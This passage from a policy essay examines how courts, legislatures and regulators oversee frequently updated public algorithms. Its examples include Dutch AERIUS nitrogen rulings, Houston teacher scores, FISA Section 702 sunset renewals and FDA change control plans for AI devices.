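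European nature law requires certainty beforehand that a project will not damage a protected site. The court gave monitoring only a supplementary role, so the province could not rely on a promise to monitor the results and adjust later. Under such a law, an agency cannot defend an unproven optimizer on the grounds that later updates will correct its errors.

The wait for a final ruling caused lasting problems. In the programme's first eighteen months, people had applied for 4,299 permits and reported another 3,103 smaller projects. The Council of State put about 200 similar cases on hold while it asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the programme was lawful, then rejected the programme in May 2019. The government is still trying to legalize projects that went ahead based on a report alone. *Kroniek Stikstof*, a review of Dutch nitrogen rulings, reports that the government recently gave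 itself three more years (van Velzen - de Boer, 2025).

### Which release the court applies

Dutch judges ask whether the authority used the software release in force on the day it decided. The municipality of Gulpen-Wittem used the wrong release for a plan to build a single house and never supplied the correct calculation, so the Council of State required a new decision in December 2024.

A newer software release does not undermine a decision that was correct when the authority made it. In July 2025, opponents of a house in Mechelen argued that a more recent release might give a different result, but the Council of State held that this did not follow just because the release was newer. A month earlier, a court in The Hague had considered the nature permit for Schiphol airport. Shortly before the permit was granted, the government had changed the nitrogen limits for some habitats, and AERIUS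 did not yet include the change. The judges still saw no concrete reason to doubt the release. Van Velzen - de Boer explains that such a reason has to exist at the time of the decision.

If a court annuls a permit, the authority must use the software release in force when it decides again. A transitional rule had required the 2023 release indefinitely for applications made before 2024. In September 2024, the Council of State set that rule aside for new decisions because the law requires the best available scientific knowledge.

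This approach prevents the AERIUS update each October from overturning every pending case, but an authority that takes too long to decide must still redo its calculations. When the 2025 release came out on 7 October 2025, every procedure without a final decision needed a new calculation, according to the explanatory text on Internetconsultatie, the government's consultation website. If AERIUS changed weekly, officials would struggle to finish the paperwork before their calculations went out of date.

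Court cases can outlast several software releases. The minister approved an extension of the A15 motorway in February 2017, and the Council of State ruled on it more than six years later (Valkering, 2023, *Noot bij ABRvS 5 april 2023*). The judges accepted the 25-kilometre limit, which AERIUS did not have when the minister first decided.

The law can also change while the software stays the same, so the same AERIUS result can lead to a different decision. Developers used to avoid needing a permit by subtracting the nitrogen of a site's existing use from that of the new project. In December 2024 the Council of State ruled, with retroactive effect, that a project relying on this subtraction needs a permit. It extended the ruling to zoning plans on 14 January 2026, as a minister told parliament in *Problematiek rondom stikstof en PFAS* (Ministerie van Landbouw, Visserij, Voedselzekerheid en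 Natuur, 2026).

### Houston's teachers and the scores nobody could check

Publishing data and assumptions would not have been enough for teachers in Houston, Texas, who needed to check individual scores. From 2011 the school district rated them partly by their students' progress in standardized tests. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with secret software. It compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average, and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

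$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{teacher's score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five groups. An expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, but the two values led to different ratings. The district aimed to remove at least 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The union and nine teachers sued in 2014. Judge Stephen Smith noted in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that the school district had admitted teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The school district did not check the scores either. Even the teachers' expert failed to reproduce them, although he had far more access to the underlying code than a teacher would.

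The scores also depended on one another. Suppose three teachers' students improve by 10, 12 and 14 points. The average is 12, so the teachers score −2, 0 and +2. If the last figure is corrected to 20, the average rises to 14 and the scores become −4, −2 and +6. Correcting one teacher's data has lowered the other two teachers' scores. The district refused to correct individual scores for this reason, and because SAS would have charged for a new analysis. Smith concluded that no teacher could verify her score without the data behind everyone else's.

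He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples had been destroyed, and the appeals court held that the controllers should have had the chance to test them independently. An agency that overwrites an old version of its software destroys evidence in much the same way.

Smith let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial but dismissed their claim that the scores were irrational, because the US Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". This distinction matters for any archive of old software, because running a program again can show whether it followed its own rules but not whether those rules measure good teaching.

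Education Week (2017) reported that the two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

### The visa tool that was gone before the hearing

The UK Home Office sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool" that rated each one red, amber or green. Applicants of certain nationalities got higher risk scores, which brought closer scrutiny and more refusals. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, argued that this was race discrimination. The charity also described a feedback loop, in which refusals helped keep a nationality on the suspect list, which led to more refusals.

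The charity went to court in June 2020. On 3 August the government's lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. According to Computer Weekly, they added that this did not mean the minister accepted the allegations. According to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*, the charity had asked for an order to stop the tool pending a review, and the Home Office agreed to stop using it before any hearing. The Home Office also promised to assess any new system's effects on equality and data protection, and to publish the assessments.

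But no judge decided whether the Home Office could score applicants by nationality. The department promised a redesign by 30 October 2020. *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023* (Neal, 2023) found that the replacement still had "interim" status more than two years later, with too little routine checking of whether it worked. In May 2023 the Home Office changed the routing process again with its *Complexity Application Routing Solution (Visits)* (2023). Officials could have used a 2020 judgment to learn which uses of nationality to avoid in every later version.

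### When a new version ends the case

US federal courts decide only live disputes. A case becomes *moot* when a ruling would no longer make a practical difference to the people involved. Changing a policy may end a claimant's case if she wants only an order to stop the policy, but usually not if she wants compensation for past harm.

A defendant could exploit this by stopping when someone sues and starting again after the case is over. Under the *voluntary cessation* rule, the defendant therefore has to prove that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court applied the rule to the case of Yonas Fikre, a US citizen whom the government had put on its No Fly List. The government removed him in 2016, after he sued, and later declared that it would not relist him based on the information it had at the time. The Court unanimously let his case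 continue because the government had not ruled out relisting him for similar conduct in the future. Justice Neil Gorsuch called the government's burden "formidable" (Howe 2024, *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward*).

The rule also allowed the Houston case to continue. The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and calculated no scores for 2015–16, but it was still considering buying such scores again.

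Another exception covers disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The claimant must show that the conduct ends too soon for a court to finish reviewing it, and that she can reasonably expect to face it again.

Suppose a driver sues over a parking price of €4, and the court rules eighteen months and about 78 versions later. If she wants a refund, the court can still decide the case. If she argues that the city may not use parking to raise revenue, she can still get an order as long as the current version is designed to raise revenue. In a 1993 case against Jacksonville, Florida, the Supreme Court held that a city could not end a dispute by replacing an ordinance with another that disadvantaged the same people in the same fundamental way.

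Her position is weaker if a faulty sensor caused the price and the city repaired it the next Monday. A week is too short for a lawsuit, but she must also show that she is likely to face the same fault again. The voluntary cessation rule might help, because it puts the burden on the city to show that the price won't return. A city that lets an optimizer set prices can hardly promise never to return to €4, since similar data would produce the same price. But the rule exists to stop defendants from avoiding a judgment, and a court might be less suspicious of a routine Monday update.

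English courts have more discretion. In *ex parte Salem* (1999), an asylum seeker was challenging the loss of his benefits when the government granted him refugee status. The House of Lords declined to hear his appeal, which had become *academic*, meaning that its outcome would have no practical effect. But it said that courts may hear an academic public-law case if there is a good reason in the public interest. It gave the example of a separate point of statutory interpretation that does not require detailed study of the facts and affects many similar cases.

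A dispute over whether the city may seek revenue would fit that example well, but one over whether its demand estimate was reasonable in the first week of March would not, because a judge would have to study one week's data for a model that nobody uses any more. In both countries, then, a challenge to the objective or the permitted actions is more likely to survive updates than a challenge to one set of parameters.

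### What a court needs to re-run a decision

If the case does continue, someone may have to run the old version again. The table lists what that takes.

| Record | Why the court needs it |
|---|---|
| Code, including the software it depends on | A later library may round or sort numbers differently |
| Fitted parameters | The same code gives another result after retraining |
| Inputs about the claimant | Someone may have typed in the wrong income or barn type |
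| Settings | These include the objective, the permitted actions and any thresholds |
| Random seed | A program that experiments at random draws its numbers from this starting value |
| State of other cases | Scores or places may depend on everyone else's data at that moment |

Agencies most easily overlook the last two. If Greece had kept a traveller's form and Eva's code but not the list of other arrivals that day, nobody could have checked why the system chose her for a test.

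Dutch courts have divided some of this work between the parties. An authority must disclose, unprompted, the choices it made when entering data into AERIUS. Opponents can get the standard data on request, but they should ask in time and, if possible, name the data they want. In July 2025 a Dutch court found a nitrogen assessment for Leeuwarden air base inadequate because the military had withheld flight data, and the authority that granted the permit had not seen the data either.

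### What European law makes agencies keep and explain

The EU AI Act requires automatic event logs for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used to evaluate employees, decide on public benefits and examine visa applications. AERIUS and a parking optimizer would probably not count as high-risk. Once these duties apply, suppliers and users will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Suppliers will also have to keep technical documents for ten years after putting the system on the market.

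Six months of logs cover about 26 of the 78 versions in an eighteen-month case. A claimant who learns in the seventh month that software scored her may find that the agency has lawfully deleted the log. The documents are kept much longer and must describe relevant changes to the system, but a description of a change can't replace the old parameters. The Act requires logs that make a system's operation traceable, and these can contain much less than a court would need to run the system again.

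EU data protection law gives individuals a separate right to an explanation. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet scored her too low. In 2019 an Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the score, but she got no further information. When she tried to enforce the order, another court appointed an expert to say what information the firm had to give her. This included her data, the formula and the value the formula gave to each item. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a year of scores produced by the same formula, from six months before hers to six months after, so that she could check the firm's answer.

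The Court of Justice of the European Union required less in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. It need not disclose the algorithm, according to Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must submit the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

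The words "actually applied" imply that a firm cannot satisfy the duty by describing its current model. The Court also suggested telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which a firm can work out only with the old version. But a correct account of the principles will not reveal an arithmetic mistake. The expert's list of comparable scores could reveal one, but only if the scoring rule stayed the same. If the rule were updated weekly, a year of scores would come from about 52 versions, and only the scores from one week would be comparable with the claimant's.

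### Choosing a remedy

Judges can avoid most of these difficulties by reviewing how an agency makes and tests its updates. The Council of State took a similar approach in 2017, when it examined the assumptions behind thousands of permits at once. A court could likewise ask who may change the parking objective and how engineers test a new model, and its ruling would bind later versions. The court that held Deanna Amato's Robodebt demand invalid did not have to re-run anything, because the method could not establish a debt. But mistakes still occur under a sound process, and a teacher who lost her job through a data-entry error needs someone to examine her own score.

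That requires archiving old parameters and inputs. For most systems, storing 78 sets of parameters is inexpensive. Storing inputs costs more, and the greater concern is privacy. To verify one Houston teacher's score, a court would need test results for thousands of children. The court could have an independent expert run the old version in confidence, so that neither the teacher nor her lawyer saw those results. The AI Act sets a minimum storage period of six months, but a law could instead base the period on the time allowed for lawsuits and appeals.

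Deciding again under the current version, as the Dutch do after annulling a permit, makes sense when the decision concerns the future. A permit for an unbuilt barn should rest on the latest estimate of how the barn will affect a bog. The remedy works badly for past wrongs, since a new score from 2017 could not show whether the district had treated a teacher properly in 2013. If the software changes weekly, an agency that loses could also decide again under a newer version, and the claimant would have to start another case. Courts can sometimes avoid this. In a case about a hotel in Schagen, the Council of State found fault with the original nitrogen study but upheld the plan's effects, because the opponents had given it no reason to doubt a new study.

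A stricter remedy is to presume that a decision was wrong if the agency cannot reproduce it. The agency controls the records, so it should bear the risk of losing them, and the presumption would give it a strong reason to keep an archive. This remedy suits cases in which the state takes away someone's job, benefit or money, but it is harsher when a third party has relied on the decision. If a province could not reproduce an old AERIUS result, for example, a farmer might lose a permit after already building the barn.

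The presumption must also allow for small differences, since two computers may produce results that differ in the last digit. Houston's school district argued that the Constitution did not require teachers to be able to replicate scores "down to the last decimal point". Judge Smith replied that an error of one hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating. Under a workable rule, courts would ignore a mismatch unless it could have changed the decision.

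## Surveillance under Section 702, and what sunset clauses achieve

A court examines an algorithm only if somebody sues, whereas a sunset clause makes the legislature renew a law by a fixed date or let it expire. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has had a sunset clause since 2008. Under Section 702, intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. Congress let Section 702 expire in June 2026, but the surveillance continued.

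### Three nested intervals

Congress, a special court and the agencies each decide part of the programme, at different intervals.

| Who decides | What they decide | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Whether the power exists, whom agencies may target, and for what purposes | Every two to six years |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Whether to approve the categories of information sought, and the procedures for choosing targets and for storing and searching data | Yearly |
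| National Security Agency (NSA) and FBI | Individual targets | Throughout the year |

Officials choose Section 702 targets one by one, so the program is not a policy optimizer. But a city could divide up its parking decisions in the same way, with a new price every Monday, a yearly check of the model, and a council vote every four years on the objective and the price range.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that Section 702 surveillance had 349,823 targets in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024. The figure may overstate the number of people, because agencies count each phone number or email address as a separate target unless they know that one person uses several.

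Agencies are not allowed to target Americans, but they collect what Americans write to foreign targets, and they can later search the data for a particular American. Most of the political dispute is about whether these searches should require a warrant.

The yearly court review can change the programme. In 2024 Congress added drug trafficking to the purposes of the surveillance. The court refused the first application in February 2025 because the NSA and CIA procedures did not spell out the stricter standard that protects Americans, then approved an amended version seven weeks later. The judges can also intervene between reviews, because agencies must report every breach they identify.

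A change made just after one review waits almost a full interval for the next. If changes are spread evenly over time, the average wait is half the interval. That is six months for the court, one year for Congress under a two-year sunset, and three years under a six-year one.

### Renewals from 2012 to 2024

Congress has set a new expiry date each time it has renewed Section 702, and it has made most of its changes to the provision during those renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*.

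President Barack Obama signed the first renewal on 30 December 2012, a day before the law was due to expire. The renewal extended the law for five years without significant changes. The Senate had rejected amendments that would have made the government disclose more about the court's rulings and about how many Americans the surveillance affected. Six months after the renewal, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents that showed the public how the programme worked.

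Legislators knew much more by the next deadline, at the end of 2017. ODNI had published yearly statistics since 2014, and Snowden's documents had led to several official inquiries. Congress extended the deadline by a few weeks, then renewed the law in January 2018 for six years. The law now required written rules for searching the data, which the court would review, and a record of every search term connected with an American.

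The third renewal followed revelations of hundreds of thousands of improper searches, CyberScoop reports. Congress first extended the deadline from December 2023 to 19 April 2024 through the yearly defence bill, according to Citizens for Renewing America's *FISA Section 702*. The House rejected a warrant requirement in a 212 to 212 tie. The Senate then passed the renewal shortly after midnight on the last day, and its two-year term was the shortest so far (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*).

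Supporters of the 2024 law say it made 56 changes. FBI staff now need a written justification and approval from a superior or lawyer before they search Section 702 data for an American, and the Justice Department must audit each search within 180 days. ODNI reports that the FBI used 57,094 search terms connected with Americans in the year to November 2023 and 7,413 in the year to November 2025. The law also let the government order more kinds of companies to cooperate.

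The programme had 129,080 targets in 2017, according to HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*, and more than twice as many by 2023. Congress did not vote on that growth until the 2024 renewal.

### The lapse of 2026

The two-year term ended on 20 April 2026. Three days earlier, House leaders had tried to pass a five-year renewal and then an eighteen-month one, but about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to block them (Los Angeles Times, *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed*, 2026). Shortly after 2 a.m., the House agreed to a ten-day extension. Congress added 45 more days on 30 April, hours before that extension ran out (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026).

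The House passed a three-year renewal on 29 April, by 235 votes to 191, but Republicans had attached a ban on a central bank digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* By then Democrats also objected to Bill Pulte, a housing official President Donald Trump had chosen as acting intelligence director. On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against another short extension, and Section 702 expired the next day.

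The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that collection could continue because of a transition clause. Any order or directive in force when the law expires stays in force until its own expiry date. The court had approved a new year of surveillance on 17 March 2026, so the agencies could continue collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the statute ended. After that, they would generally need a separate court order for each target.

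The government can use this overlap. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* notes that the government has previously sought to renew directives before the statute's expiry date. With yearly certifications, a two-year sunset can therefore permit almost three years of surveillance.

Before the lapse, supporters of renewal warned that the programme would "go dark". The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, disputed this in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). It noted that Yahoo refused to obey a directive in 2008, after the predecessor of Section 702 had expired, and that the court ordered the company to comply. Companies that refuse face fines of at least $250,000 a day. Defense One (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether agencies could add new targets under the old approval.

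In November 2026 the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies stopped cooperating. By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

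### What Congress was not shown

The court's ruling of March 2026 remains secret, but journalists have reported part of it. Analysts had been using software filters to pick out one American's messages from a large set of search results. The court found that this amounted to a search of that person, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which cites The New York Times and Wired. Analysts had been running such searches without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law has required since 2024. The court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters, and the Justice Department reportedly appealed.

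This is the kind of policy drift that updates can cause. Congress had tightened the rules for searches, but a software feature let staff do much the same thing without following those rules.

Eight days after the ruling, an official fact sheet reported that the FBI had complied with the rules in 98.9 percent of its searches for Americans. Such a figure is reliable only if every search is logged. Suppose staff log 10,000 searches and break the rules in 100 of them. The reported compliance rate is 99 percent, but if staff also make 1,000 unlogged searches without approval, the true rate is 90 percent. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that the filters kept searches out of both the audits and the yearly count, so part of the recent fall in FBI searches may not be real.

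The government had 180 days, until 13 September, to publish the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions. It missed the deadline, and two senators complained in October that the ruling was still secret. Even publication on 13 September would have come too late to inform the votes, because the statute was due to expire in April and actually expired in June. Some members of Congress can see the court's secret proceedings, and Senator Ron Wyden warned his colleagues on 15 April of "major compliance problems", but he could not tell the public what they were.

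### Why give a law an expiry date?

Thomas Jefferson made the best-known case for putting expiry dates on laws in a letter to James Madison on 6 September 1789. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation may not bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after that time.

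Jefferson anticipated the objection that a new generation can simply repeal laws it dislikes. He answered that repealing a law is harder than letting it expire, because factions, bribery and procedural obstacles get in the majority's way. In the US, opponents of a permanent law need the House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers, to repeal it. When a law has an expiry date, its supporters need that same agreement to renew it, and opponents only have to block renewal. In June 2026, a majority in the House was enough to end Section 702.

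That majority may not have wanted the power to end, since the same House had voted in April to renew it for three years. A power can lapse simply because legislators failed to agree on terms.

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that temporary laws help legislatures deal with new problems, which they often have to act on before they know what will work. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again with better evidence, and officials who want the law renewed have a reason to supply that evidence. This worked better for Section 702 in 2018 and 2024 than in 2012 or 2026.

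Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws. A sunset clause usually sets an end date for a rule that applies to everyone. An experimental law tries a rule on a limited group or area for a limited time, so that legislators can compare the results before extending it. A council could run such an experiment with parking by letting the optimizer set prices in two districts for a year while the others kept a fixed price, which would give it a comparison that a sunset clause alone would not.

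### What happened in the US states

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, giving its regulatory agencies expiry dates. About 35 other states followed within roughly five years. About a third of the states later repealed or suspended their laws, often because members thought the reviews weren't worth the legislative time they took.

Texas kept its system, which dates from 1977. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews about 130 agencies, usually once every twelve years, and the legislature then votes on each. The legislature has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred the work of about 50 more. Most agencies survive, but the legislature usually changes their powers or procedures, because it adopts most of the commission's recommendations.

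These totals show that expiry dates can lead to real changes, but not how many Texas would have made anyway. Merging two agencies may also leave the same staff doing the same work. Much of the credit probably belongs to the commission's staff, who spend months studying an agency before the vote, because without that work an expiry date would give legislators little more than a deadline.

### Objections to sunset clauses

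Critics say that renewal becomes routine, and the unchanged renewal of 2012 and the survival of most Texas agencies support them. But a renewal can still be useful, as in 2018, when Congress required records of searches. A better test of a sunset clause is whether legislators change the terms when they receive evidence of a fault.

Expiry dates also attract lobbying. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that temporary tax breaks let politicians collect campaign contributions from the same companies every time a renewal comes up. Lobbyists work on permanent laws too, and a known date gives poorly funded opponents time to organize. Still, a short interval forces groups to defend their positions more often, which favours those with permanent staff. In April 2026 the director of the CIA spoke to Republican legislators himself as the Section 702 vote approached.

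Madison warned Jefferson in February 1790 that if all laws expired together, property rights would be in doubt and people would fight over the new terms. Ranchordás replies that an outdated law also undermines legal certainty, and that people can plan around an expiry date they know in advance. Her argument is stronger for a parking price than for a disabled resident's care, because knowing the date does not help someone who has no alternative. A legislature could let the optimizer's authority expire while guaranteeing care already promised.

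The objection about hostage-taking is harder to answer. Legislators can refuse to renew a law most of them want until they get something unrelated. The digital currency ban helped defeat the 2026 renewal in the Senate, and Trump later said he would oppose Section 702 unless Congress also passed his elections bill. In Texas in 2017, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up a bill to renew the state's medical licensing board because he wanted a special session on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use. He got the session, but the toilet bill failed.

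A transition clause lets surveillance continue past the deadline, which weakens threats about what will happen if the law lapses. It also weakens the pressure that the deadline is supposed to put on officials to cooperate. Requiring a separate vote on renewal would help more. Reform groups oppose renewing Section 702 through the defence bill because members would have to reject the whole bill to reject warrantless searches.

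### Expiry dates for public algorithms

France passed an experimental law of this kind for the 2024 Olympics, allowing the police and transport operators to test software that searches camera footage for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags. The permission ran from May 2023 to 31 March 2025, and before it expired, an independent committee reported mixed results. Parliament then voted to extend it to 2027 in a bill on transport security, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had too little to do with the bill as first introduced. The government proposed an extension again, to the end of 2027, in a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics.

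In the United States, the health programme Medicare began a six-state trial in January 2026 in which contractors use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments. The trial is due to end in December 2031, but Medicare's administrators chose that date, so Congress doesn't have to vote when it arrives, though the trial can still influence Congress. Neither the Medicare trial nor Section 702 surveillance is known to rewrite its own policy every week. Such frequent changes would make a renewal vote much harder.

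With a policy optimizer, the legislature would be voting on something that had changed since its last vote. The evidence would mostly concern versions no longer in use. Suppose a council renews its parking optimizer every two years if drivers find a space on at least 80 percent of attempts. They succeed 90 percent of the time for eighteen months. Then engineers install a new model, and the rate falls to 66 percent for the last six months. The average is

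$$0.75 \times 90 + 0.25 \times 66 = 84$$

so the council renews a policy whose current version fails its test. The opposite mistake is possible too, if a bad first year hides a recent improvement. Results should therefore be broken down by version, or by month if the versions are too many.

The council must also decide what happens if it does not renew. If the software stops and nobody has prepared a replacement, members will feel forced to vote for renewal. If the latest version keeps running and updating, the expiry date has no effect. A reasonable compromise is to return to the last version the council approved and stop all updates. Drivers would still see a price, but it would become less accurate every week, which would give the parking office a reason to seek renewal. If the approved version has a known fault, a simple fixed rule would be safer.

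The council could set an earlier expiry date for the most political changes. It might let parameter updates continue for the full two years, but end the authority 60 days after any change to the objective unless members approve that change.

### What a renewal file should contain

Before each vote, the legislature needs a file that compares the policy it approved with the one it is about to renew.

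| Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Every change since the last vote, sorted by layer, with the name of the person who approved it | To find changes to the objective or permitted actions that nobody voted on |
| The last approved version and the current one, run on the same recent cases | To show how many decisions differ, and for which people |
| Results by period, including harms the objective does not measure | To stop an average from hiding a recent failure |
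| All court rulings, audit findings and known breaches | To keep officials from presenting only favourable evidence |
| An independent check of what the logs leave out | To test compliance figures |
| Two or three alternative designs with their estimated effects | To give members a choice besides renewing or ending the policy |
| The expected effects of a lapse, with the forecast made before the previous deadline | To expose exaggerated warnings |

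The agency should not write the whole file itself. Australian officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and US officials published favourable compliance figures while a critical ruling stayed secret. An auditor with access to the software could run the two versions and check the logs. For surveillance, a public summary would have to omit targets and methods, but members could read the rest in secure rooms.

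The comparison is valid only if the agency has kept the old version. The comparison should also use recent cases, because two versions that agree on cases from two years ago may disagree on today's. If the policy affects what people do, as a parking price does, rerunning old data cannot show how they would have responded. For parking, the council could instead keep the last approved version running on a few streets.

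The file should be due well before the vote, perhaps six months ahead, with a short update on recent changes closer to the vote. For Section 702, that would mean releasing the previous year's court ruling before the debate began and giving members of Congress any new ruling within days. The court could also give its yearly approval several months before the statute expires instead of one, which would leave time to read the ruling and shorten the time surveillance could continue after the law expired.

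## Approving future updates in advance under EU and US product law

Product law can make the timing of the next decision depend on what changes, whereas a sunset clause fixes the date before anyone knows what will have changed. A manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them, and the regulator approves this plan together with the product. The manufacturer can then make any update within the plan and has to apply again only for changes outside it. A city council could treat its parking optimizer the same way, letting engineers refit the demand figures every week but requiring a vote on a new objective.

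### Change plans for US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software that reads scans, before companies may sell them. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. In December 2022 Congress made an exception for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan* the FDA has already authorized (section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act).

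FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that makers of AI devices include three parts in a plan. The current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three.

The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test, and asks how often updates will come and whether people or software will install them. A company can plan to retrain a model on new data, for example, or to accept images from another make of scanner, but it cannot plan to change what the device is for.

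The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. It specifies in advance which data the company will use, what result counts as a pass and how users will learn of the update. Engineers must keep the test data separate from the training data so that a model cannot pass because it was trained on the answers. If an update fails and the company cannot fix the problem, it should record the result and not release the update.

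The impact assessment compares the benefits of each change with its risks, including unintended bias. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect if the company makes all of them.

The guidance itself is not binding, but a company that departs from its authorized plan generally makes its device unlawful to sell.

Few companies use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. The researchers could not say why so few had them. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 article on medical AI, companies generally lock their models once a regulator has authorized them. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, but the US has so far produced little evidence about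 software that changes every week.

### How one device changed under its plan

Fibresolve, a program made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors recognize idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorized version 1 in 2024, together with a change plan. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the program uses version 1 when those details are missing.

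The developers themselves tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*). Version 2 detected the disease in 37 of the 83, three more than version 1, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, also three more.

Gains this small could be due to chance, but the plan required only that version 2 score no more than 10 percentage points below version 1. For *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients detected, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so version 2 passed. It also had to meet the same minimum standards as version 1.

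This kind of test can miss problems. The two versions disagreed about 10 of the 300 patients, and overall accuracy does not show which patients those were. Comparing the versions also cannot reveal a fault they share. For example, each detected only 11.8 percent of the sick patients whose lungs still worked well. The scans came from records collected between 2005 and 2018, so the test could miss a problem with today's patients.

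### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* of each high-risk system before it goes into use, to check that it meets the Act's standards on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the supplier did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those standards or alters the system's intended purpose.

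Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning in use does not count as substantial if the supplier determined it in advance and described it in the technical documents for the first assessment. But the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. A supplier could promise to keep new parameters within stated error limits, or write that the system "will adapt to new data", which would cover almost any change.

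A strict reading also has drawbacks. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the burden of repeated assessments often leads manufacturers to sell models that never change. The reform would add change plans to EU device law, but these would help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies for assessment.

The Act's high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The supplier of such a system carries out the conformity assessment itself. A welfare agency that builds its own software can therefore choose which future changes to plan, assess the plan, and later judge whether an update fits it. Authorities can investigate afterwards, but the Act does not require outside approval of the range of changes in advance, whereas the FDA does.

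None of this applies to benefit systems yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for systems on the Act's own high-risk list to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Canada's duty to reassess

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making was written for government software. It requires a federal department to complete an *algorithmic impact assessment* before it puts a system into use. This questionnaire rates the system's likely effects on a scale from I to IV. The department must publish the result and update it when the system's functions or scope change.

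A new objective would probably trigger an update, but retraining might not, because the system's functions and scope could stay the same even if retraining changed which applicants it refused. The department also answers the questionnaire itself, and Parliament does not vote on the result.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can use. It cites a study that found Canada's federal AI register offers "visibility without contestability". An impact assessment could have the same problem, since an applicant who sees that it is out of date still needs a way to make the department act.

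### Comparing each update with the approved version

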